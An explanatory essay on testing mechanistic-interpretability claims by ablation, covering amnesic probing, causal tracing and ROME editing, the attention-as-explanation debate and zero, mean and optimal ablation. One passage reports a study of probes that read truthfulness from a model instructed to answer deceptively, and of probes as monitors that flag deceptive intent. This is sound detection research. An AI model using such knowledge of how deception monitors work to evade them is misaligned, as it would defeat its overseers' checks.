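# Testing explanations of language-model behaviour with controlled ablation

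## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what an ablation can test

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. Nobody writes down the method the model uses to add two numbers or pick the right verb form. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such methods from the computation inside the network. They usually explain a behaviour by identifying a part of the network and describing what it does. Controlled ablation is a way to test this kind of explanation. Researchers remove the part, leave the rest as intact as possible, and check whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Neuroscientists reason in the same way when damage to one brain region leads to the loss of one ability.

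Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts of a system, the causal interactions between them and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. Saying that a model predicts the next word, or that it multiplies matrices, is true but only redescribes what needs explaining. They use the interventionist definition of "cause" from the philosophy of science, under which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. An ablation is a rough attempt at such an intervention.

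### Inside a transformer

Today's AI assistants run mostly on one architecture, the transformer. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update for one layer as a sum. In words, and leaving out a rescaling step:

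stream after the layer = stream before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. This makes ablation practical, since an experimenter can delete one term from the sum and let the computation continue. But every later component then computes its term from an altered stream, which causes much of the trouble with ablation.

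An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from that position and each earlier one, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and writes a weighted mix of the information at those positions into the stream. Each layer has many heads working in parallel. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get an intermediate vector, usually a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the stream's size. The entries of the intermediate vector are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for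 the next token. An activation is any number or vector that the network computes along the way.

### Active, informative, needed

Suppose a researcher says that one attention head explains how a model completes a certain kind of phrase. This could mean that the head is active during the task, for example that its output is large or that it attends to a sensible word. It could also mean that the head's output carries information about the answer, or that the model's success depends on the head. Recordings of normal runs can settle the first two claims but not the third, because the third is about what the model would do if the head's output differed from what it is in those runs.

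Researchers usually look for information in a model with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the property in readable form. But the probe is not part of the model, and its accuracy does not depend on what the later layers do. Barez and colleagues list several reasons a good score can mislead: the probe may have learned a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech; later layers may never use the property; and a sufficiently flexible probe can fit noise. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but we would not conclude that the pond represents the word.

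In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context, uses the linguistic information that probes can find in its vectors. For each of six linguistic properties, they trained a linear probe on the vectors that feed BERT's word-prediction layer and erased the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes until none could beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT predicted words from the remaining information, and compared this with erasing the same number of random directions. A probe could detect whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information changed word-prediction accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing named-entity information (whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place and so on)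 lowered it to 83.1%, while erasing random directions left it at 92.6%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the loss in word-prediction accuracy. The phrase-boundary result applies only to the vectors feeding the word-prediction layer, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The same experiment shows why an ablation needs a control. Erasing grammatical dependency labels meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and word-prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 7.1%. Removing the same number of dimensions at random lowered it to 12.3%, so only about five points of the 87-point fall are evidence that BERT needs dependency labels. The rest could come from the damage of removing so many dimensions. Elazar and colleagues still count dependency information as important, which seems generous given that margin. *Improving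 Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports a rerun with somewhat different figures but the same overall pattern.

More recent work points the same way. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, when the model is instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They then ranked the features twice, by their weight in the probe and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared twelve features. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on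 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The result for the probe-only features is the informative one, because the higher figures partly reflect how the shared features were selected, which required the answer to be sensitive to them.

A poor probe score does not prove that a model ignores the information either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. Its probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet swapping those activations flipped the model's answer. Probing is still useful for finding candidates for an intervention because it takes little compute. If the aim is only to raise an alarm, as with a filter that flags signs of deceptive intent, it may be enough that a probe can read the information.

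### Two explanations, one removal

A made-up example shows how an intervention distinguishes between explanations when observation cannot. A model is given 1,000 prompts. Each contains a two-word phrase, such as "prime minister", and later ends on the first word of that phrase. The model must choose the second word from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. It chooses correctly on 900 prompts. On those 900, one attention head puts most of its weight on the correct word earlier in the text. On the 100 failures, which involve rare phrases, the head attends mostly to other words.

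In the copying explanation, the head finds the word and writes it into the residual stream, and the model outputs it. In the memory explanation, the MLPs supply the word from common phrases learned in training, and the head also finds the word, but later layers don't use what it writes. Both explanations account for the 90% accuracy and the attention pattern, including the pattern in the failures.

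| | Copying | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact model | 90% | 90% |
| Prompts on which the head attends to the right word | 90% | 90% |
| Predicted accuracy without the head | 25% | 90% |
| Predicted accuracy without a different head from the same layer | about 90% | about 90% |

The last row is the matched control, a removal of the same size and kind applied to a part that the explanation does not name. If the control also reduced accuracy to 25%, the fall would not be evidence for copying. If the model copies on 40% of the prompts and remembers on the other 60%, removing the named part should give an intermediate accuracy of 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 90% = 64%.

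The memory explanation predicts an unchanged 90%, but so does a third possibility, that the intact model uses the head and the MLPs compensate when it is removed. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that redundant representations or alternative pathways may preserve a behaviour after information is erased. An unchanged 90% would therefore refute the claim that the model needs the head, but leave open whether the model normally uses it.

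Ablation experiments measure whether a component is necessary, sufficient and specific for a behaviour. It is necessary (the behaviour "needs" it) if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if the behaviour survives with only that component working. It is specific if removing it harms that behaviour but not others. Barez and colleagues turn each property into a score, which can be calculated for the example.

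The necessity score is the fraction of performance lost after the removal. Under the copying explanation, it is 1 − 25/90, or 0.72. This is below 1 even though the ability is entirely gone, because guessing still gives a score of 25%. Subtracting the guessing rate from both figures first would give a necessity score of 1.

To test sufficiency, the experimenter instead replaces the activations of everything outside the component with reference values and measures accuracy again. If accuracy were then 81%, the score would be 81/90, or 0.9. A single head rarely scores this high because it depends on earlier layers for its input, so researchers mostly test sufficiency on a circuit, a set of components and connections that they propose as the whole mechanism.

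Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on all the behaviours tested. If removing a component lowers phrase completion by 65 points, grammar by 3 and arithmetic by 2, its specificity for phrase completion is 65/70, or 0.93. If grammar and arithmetic fell by 40 and 25 points instead, it would be 0.5. The score depends heavily on which other behaviours the experimenter tests, and leaving out the most affected one makes a component look more specific than it is.

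None of the scores establishes a cause without further assumptions, such as that the ablation removed what the explanation names and little else. Researchers seldom state these assumptions. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, though they chose the papers deliberately rather than at random.

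### Whether a model uses a concept, and how

The theory of causal abstraction makes precise the limit of even a clean result. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask when a simple causal model, with a few variables that a person can understand, is a faithful simplification of a network with billions. They need only three variables to describe an ablation: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the experimenter has erased the concept. The output is what the network normally produces, unless the switch is on and the input involves the concept, in which case it is a specified degraded behaviour. The ablation has succeeded if the real network matches this description.

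The description has no variable for the concept, so it does not specify which values the concept can take or how the output varies with them. Geiger and colleagues conclude that ablation studies try to determine whether a model uses a concept but do not describe how the model uses it.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that shows the difference between what an explanation claims and what an ablation can test, although they use it to argue for testing interpretations on unfamiliar data. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "el", and one neuron controls that choice. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron may respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's sex, which would be ordinary grammar. Removing the neuron eliminates the masculine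 article in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right. Distinguishing them requires inputs with only one of the two properties, such as a male nurse, or an intervention that sets the neuron to the value it has on another sentence.

### Just-so stories

Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) is named for the field's habit of leaving explanations untested. It compares many accounts of trained networks to just-so stories, such as how the leopard got his spots, because they assign a purpose to a trait without asking how the trait arose. One of its examples is the claim that a model has learned grammar because its vectors for grammatically linked words lie close together. The model may have learned grammar, but words like "football" and "match" also often occur together, and that alone could bring their vectors together.

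Saphra's first warning is that a pattern inside a network may be a leftover, like the human tailbone, which once had a function and has lost it. She therefore recommends studying earlier stages of training as well as the finished model. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, 2026) gives an example. Neurons that respond to a single output class seemed a promising way to understand image classifiers, until researchers found that such neurons damage performance. Later work traced them to an early phase of training. An ablation can expose such a leftover, since the model does as well or better without it, but ablating the finished model cannot reveal the leftover's history. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes language models whose accuracy is below chance for part of training, when copying a repeated name already does harm and the mechanism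 that later suppresses the copying is still weak. Tests on the final model alone would largely miss that sequence.

Her second warning is about interventions themselves. Saphra insists that causal claims require them, but an intervention also puts the network into a state that may never have occurred in training, and the network can then behave erratically whether or not the altered part belonged to its strategy. In the phrase-completion example, a fall to 25% might mean that the model had lost its copying head, or that the later layers worked badly because a term they usually receive was missing from the stream. The control head only partly separates these possibilities, because later layers can rely more on the ordinary output level of one head than on that of another the same size. Many experimenters therefore replace an activation with its average or its value on another input instead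 of setting it to zero.

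## How untested explanations become accepted

Researchers can rely on an explanation for years before anyone tests it. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes how this happens. Researchers have an intuition about why their method works, give it a technical-sounding name, and present it in the same tone as their measurements. Readers take it for a finding, and later papers cite it as known. The paper's leading example is batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks.

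### Internal covariate shift

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. At each step the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of the network's error) and its gradient (how the loss would change with each weight), and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the early layers change at every step, the later layers keep receiving different inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, named this change in the distribution of activations "internal covariate shift" and argued that it slows training. Their remedy was to rescale each activation using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch:

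normalised activation = (activation − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

The network then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another, so it can recover the original scale if that works better. With this change, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in one-fourteenth as many training steps.

The speed-up was large, and batch normalisation became a default part of most networks. But faster training could not show that reduced shift was the cause, because normalisation has other effects. Ioffe and Szegedy themselves mentioned that it makes gradients depend less on the scale of the weights. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that "internal covariate shift" sounds measurable, yet Ioffe and Szegedy never specified how to measure it, so the claim was too vague to be clearly true or false. In the same year as Ioffe and Szegedy's paper, Noh, Hong and Han wrote that it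 "is well known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks very hard to optimise. *Normalization Propagation* (2016), which proposes a rival method, credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying "an important problem".

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the explanation that batch normalisation works by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They trained three versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. One had no batch normalisation, one had it, and one had it with random noise added straight after each normalisation layer. The noise had a non-zero mean and a distribution that changed at every training step, which made the layer inputs less stable than those of the unnormalised network. If the explanation were right, the noisy version should have lost most of the benefit of batch normalisation.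 Instead, it trained almost as well as the version without noise and much better than the unnormalised network.

The same noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all, which shows how severe it was. This result is also consistent with a weaker claim, that batch normalisation helps a network tolerate unstable inputs, since each normalisation layer can remove part of the noise added below it. The experiment refutes only the claim that batch normalisation speeds up training by making the inputs more stable.

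Since "internal covariate shift" had no fixed meaning, a defender could also reply that the experiment had disturbed the wrong quantity. Santurkar and colleagues then tried a definition closer to the original concern. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again. The distance between the two gradients measures how much the earlier updates changed what the layer needs to learn. Networks with batch normalisation often had as much of this shift as networks without it, or more. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear functions, the unnormalised version had almost no shift. The normalised version trained far better, even though its two gradients were nearly uncorrelated.

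Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change more gradually as the weights change, so the algorithm can safely take larger steps. They measured this smoothing and proved that a single added layer produces it under fairly mild conditions. They also found that other forms of normalisation smooth the loss and speed up training to a similar degree, even when they make layer inputs shift more than in an unnormalised network. This is better evidence than the original explanation had. But they did not test smoothness as they had tested stability, which would have meant keeping the normalisation while making the loss rough again. *Normalization Techniques in Training DNNs* (2020), a survey, cites several other theories, including one that attributes the benefit to separating a weight vector's length from its direction.

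### The case for speculation

Lipton and Steinhardt also criticised their own work. Steinhardt admits that in a 2017 paper with Koh and Liang, he wrote that high-dimensional data with many irrelevant features gives an attacker more room to construct attacks, although they had run no experiment on the effect of dimensionality. In a 2015 paper with Liang, he used "coverage" as an explanation without defining it. He recalls that they wanted to convey half-formed intuitions that mattered to the work, and were reluctant to label a core part of the argument as speculative.

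Speculation is also the source of testable explanations. The idea of internal covariate shift led to batch normalization, one of the most widely used methods in the field, whether or not the idea explains why the method works. The proposal that induction heads explain in-context learning gave experimenters a specific part of the model to remove. Lipton and Steinhardt don't object to speculation that readers can recognise as such. They praise the 2014 paper that introduced dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The paper compares dropout at length with sexual reproduction, but in a section headed "Motivation", where readers are unlikely to mistake the comparison for a result.

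Lipton and Steinhardt also accept that strict standards have drawbacks. A breakthrough paper on image classification combined several techniques without ablations, and several of them later proved unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive and the results so important that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. They would rather authors break the standards than withhold an idea they could not otherwise share.

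When papers cite an explanation, they sometimes drop the wording that marked it as untested. Ioffe and Szegedy wrote in the body of their paper that they "expect" a fixed input distribution to speed up training, but their abstract states as fact that a changing one slows it down. Later papers repeated the abstract's version.

### Attention weights as reasons

Attention gives each word a weight, so it is easy to colour the words by weight and take the brightest ones to be the model's reasons. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, cite a series of papers that treat attention this way, and note that one of the two had done so himself. They tested the idea mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, which the network uses to classify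 the text.

They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, attention's average correlation with the gradient was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts.

Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights in the trained network. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the output. In one negative film review, the largest attention weight was on "waste". Moving that weight to "was" gave the same confidently negative score, and shuffling changed the score by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention heat maps do not show why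 a model made its prediction and, like Saphra later, warned against just-so stories.

There were exceptions. For hospital records that indicated diabetes, a few words largely determined the output, and changing the attention did change it. Attention also agreed much better with the gradient (0.65 for film reviews) in simple networks that process each word separately. A recurrent network mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's vector, so the vector that receives a high weight at "waste" may describe much of the sentence.

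Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights. A network computes these weights with a component trained jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead set them from outside, separately for each text, and did not show that any trained network would produce them. A yes-or-no classifier also reduces a film review of about 179 words to a single number, so many weightings can be expected to give the same number. Finally, finding a second possible explanation does not show that the first is false.

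They also ran the ablation that the dispute needed, training the same networks with every word's weight fixed at the same value. The scores are F1, which combines how many true cases a classifier finds with how many of its positive answers are right:

| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia in hospital records | 0.938 | 0.899 |
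| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news (AG News) | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20 Newsgroups) | 0.942 | 0.934 |

The networks hardly need attention in the last three tasks, so altering it could not have made much difference. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped the two topic tasks from their other experiments, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

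Next, they trained a second network to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. Its F1 scores were close to the originals on all four remaining tasks, though on most of them its attention could not differ as much as when Jain and Wallace set the weights separately for each text. To see whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they gave each set to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network's F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. The original attention therefore identifies words that matter for the task. But, as with a probe, another network's success with the weights does not show that the original network relied on them.

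The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that alternative attention weights exist for some tasks, and said this should make anyone looking for one true account of a prediction cautious. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which matches how the model actually reached its output. Attention maps are often plausible, but that is weak evidence of faithfulness, since researchers have found plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Serrano and Smith also tested attention in 2019, by counting how many words they had to delete to change the model's decision. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports their finding that attention combined with the gradient was better than attention alone at predicting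 which words mattered.

More recent work has examined the same question in transformers that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) made small models attend more to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help a model retain context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16–24%, at least over short distances. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, may have worsened in the larger one, and improved in some cases but worsened in others in OPT-1.3B. Yet replacing the prepositions in a text usually harmed OPT's predictions more than replacing the same number of content words. OPT's predictions therefore depended on the prepositions, even though increasing attention to them did not help overall. The LLaMA results come from only two random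 seeds, and the intervention was applied to every head at once, which could hide a benefit in a few of them. The results are evidence against treating average attention as a measure of importance, but weaker evidence about what a particular head does.

Engineers still use attention as a measure of importance. Dangal and Shakya point to methods that save memory on long texts by keeping the tokens that have received the most attention and discarding the rest. Among researchers, the debate has shifted towards defining faithfulness so that an experiment can check it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls importance scores faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions and the model was trained to handle those interventions. The training requirement addresses Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to attention weights that no trained network would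 produce.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

The other language-model case began with an experiment. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

- The clean run processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the model predicts "Seattle".
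- The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
- The restoration run keeps the noise but puts back one activation from the clean run.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored activation carries information about the fact. On 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at one middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6.

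Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. To test this, they developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats an MLP's second matrix as a memory that links subjects to their properties and changes one link. For example, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should answer "Paris" however the question is worded, and its answers about other landmarks should stay the same. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one for essentially all the edited prompts and for 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects, the correct answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Averaged over facts, edits worked best in the middle layers, roughly the ones tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation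 that the MLPs in those layers store the facts.

ROME was a real advance, and its edits were a serious test of where a model stores facts. But a successful edit in one place shows that the place can hold a fact, not that the model had stored the fact there before the edit. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked the inference one fact at a time. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. Tracing placed many of them outside the early-to-middle layers that editors usually change. For each fact and layer, they compared two numbers. One was the share of the lost probability that restoring the MLP outputs around that layer recovered:

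tracing effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 with the clean input and 0.001 with the corrupted input. If a restoration at one layer raised the corrupted probability to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 0.54. The other number was how far a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of a new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

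If the location of a fact determined where to edit it, edit success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The further experiments support the finding better. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage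 points. It added the most when the task was to make a model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is almost the situation that causal tracing creates.

Hase and colleagues interpret their results to mean that tracing and editing provide different information. Tracing finds where information about a fact is present as the model runs. An edit at one layer may be able to override what the other layers have contributed, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. Tracing is still useful as a description, and it helped show that MLPs matter at the last token of the subject, which is also where ROME works best on average. But a successful edit doesn't prove that a fact is stored at the edited location unless the same edit fails elsewhere. Hase and colleagues caution that they studied only two models and short English prompts.

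In 2026 researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), a new editing method, uses it to justify its choice of a block of six layers in each model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) describes tracing as a widely adopted standard that often fails to find the best layer. In one of its tests on GPT-2 XL, edits at the layer chosen by tracing scored 0.69. Trying every layer gave a score of 0.83 with the best single layer for the whole dataset and 0.89 with the best layer for each item. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

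Other results support tracing more. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, edits work better at the layers and words with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that editing layers chosen by tracing does slightly better on most measures than always editing the last three. These studies compare one set of layers with another, so their findings could hold even if tracing gives little information about where to edit an individual fact.

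How well tracing predicts which layers can be edited successfully also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines two models that generate text by filling in blanks rather than writing from left to right. Tracing results matched editing success across layers almost perfectly in one model (a correlation of 0.98) but only weakly in the other (0.33), where edits also worked well in many layers that tracing had ranked low. The paper chose where to edit by measuring how well the edits themselves worked.

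## What to put in place of a removed activation, and how the network compensates

Unlike causal tracing, which restores one activation in a damaged run, ablation removes an activation, and the experimenter has to put something in its place. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that a transformer has no value that means "this component is absent". Later layers add and multiply whatever number they receive. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary replacement, because there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for most activations.

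### Four replacements

Let a(x) be the activation that a component computes on input x. The four common methods replace it as follows:

- Zero ablation uses 0.
- Mean ablation uses the average of a(x′) over a dataset of inputs x′.
- Resample ablation uses a(x′) for a single input x′ drawn at random from the dataset.
- Optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the model's predictions least, on average over the dataset.

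None of these values depends on x, so all four methods remove everything the activation carried about the current input. Li and Janson (2024) call this total ablation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Counterfactual ablation, a popular alternative, takes the value from a matched prompt, such as the same sentence with other names. Li and Janson class it as partial because the two prompts share most of their words, so the replacement may still carry useful information about x. The method also needs a matched prompt for every input, which is hard to construct for many behaviours.

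*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resample ablation replaces the variation with that from another input.

### A head that outputs 5 or 3

Suppose a head outputs 5 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 3 when it is singular, and half the sentences in the dataset have plural subjects. The output is then 4, plus 1 for a plural subject or minus 1 for a singular one. A later layer subtracts 4 and uses the result as evidence for a plural verb. The last column gives the average squared difference between this result after ablation and its value in the intact model.

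| Replacement | Value the later layer receives | Evidence for a plural verb | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 3, correctly | +1 or −1, correctly | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 | 17 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 5 or 3, at random | +1 or −1, at random | 2 |
| Optimal | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Zeroing the head removes the feature and also the constant 4, which the later layer is adjusted to receive. This produces evidence for a singular verb four times as strong as any in the intact model. Mean ablation removes only the feature and leaves no evidence either way. Resampling leaves evidence of normal strength that is wrong half the time. In every case the model picks the right verb only half the time, so counting correct answers would show no difference between the methods.

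The right choice depends on the explanation being tested. If the claim is that the head passes on whether the subject is plural, mean ablation removes exactly that information and keeps the head's average output. Zero ablation removes the average too, so it is the more natural test of whether the model needs the head at all. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation for this purpose, and treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

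Mean ablation also depends on the dataset. If 90% of the sentences had plural subjects, the mean would be 4.8, which is fairly strong evidence for a plural verb. If all of them did, the mean would be 5 and the ablation would change nothing, even if the model relied heavily on the head. Mean ablation can therefore test only for information that varies within the dataset.

Any of these methods can also give later layers input they never receive in normal use. This head never outputs 0 or 4. It does output 5 and 3, but resampling can combine a "singular" signal from one sentence with other activations that still mark the subject as plural. Li and Janson argue that nearly every internal intervention creates some abnormal combination, because a neuron's value is usually almost predictable from the others in its layer. They think this matters only if later layers respond differently as a result.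 Training the model with dropout could make zero a recognised sign of absence, but it would produce a different model, probably a more redundant one that is harder to explain.

### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson start from a question: how well could the model have performed without the component? They answer it by searching for the best constant:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x; a), M(x))

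Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two predictions are. No formula gives a* directly, so it is estimated by starting from the mean and improving it step by step with the kind of algorithm used to train networks.

They take the minimum because a replacement can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input, and spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or as something unlike any input in training. All total ablations delete the same information, so if one does more damage than another, the excess must come from spoofing. In the example, the error of 1 under mean ablation comes from losing the feature, and the other 16 points under zero ablation come from the false information.

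No total ablation does less damage than replacing the activation with a*, the constant with the lowest loss. A random replacement, such as a resampled value, has an average loss equal to the average of the losses from the constants it could take, and that average cannot be lower than the loss from a*.

In the example, the best constant is also the mean because the later layer only subtracts 4. Real layers are more complicated. If another neuron fired only for values between 3.5 and 4.5, mean ablation would activate it, although the intact head never does. If that did enough harm, the best constant would lie outside that range.

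Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), a common task in ablation studies. If a prompt introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They ablated each attention head and MLP in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage measured with the three older methods came from the replacement value, not the missing information. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.83 for both resampling and mean ablation.

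Optimal ablation does not remove all spoofing, since any replacement value may convey something to later layers. Like mean ablation, it also preserves any constant contribution that is useful on every prompt in the dataset. A small effect therefore means that a constant can replace the component on these inputs, but the component may still matter on others.

The method also changes the results of causal tracing in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson removed the subject of a factual prompt using a fitted constant instead of Meng and colleagues' random noise. At the last token of the prompt, restoring the best block of five attention layers then recovered 43% of the lost probability, compared with at most 20% with noise. Blocks in the middle of the network, which seem to matter little, recovered 1.7% on average, compared with 7.0% with noise. The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson fitted each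 constant to make the restoration work as well as possible. The lower figures for the middle layers are more convincing, since the fitting should have raised those too.

### When the replacement changes the answer

Sometimes the choice of replacement decides which component appears responsible. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. To find the head that drives it, the researcher ablated the heads of that layer one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences with repeated tokens. The feature's activation changed as follows:

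| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation suggests that head 3 drives the feature. Mean ablation changes the feature most when applied to head 2, which appears to suppress it slightly, and gives no sign that head 3 drives it. The researcher had partly drafted an explanation with head 3 as the cause before trying mean ablation.

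The mean-ablation result does not rule out a role for head 3, though. The averages came from the same sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals that a repetition has occurred, its average output may have preserved part of that signal. Averages from text without repetitions would have given a better test. The comparison covered only one layer of one model and did not include resampling.

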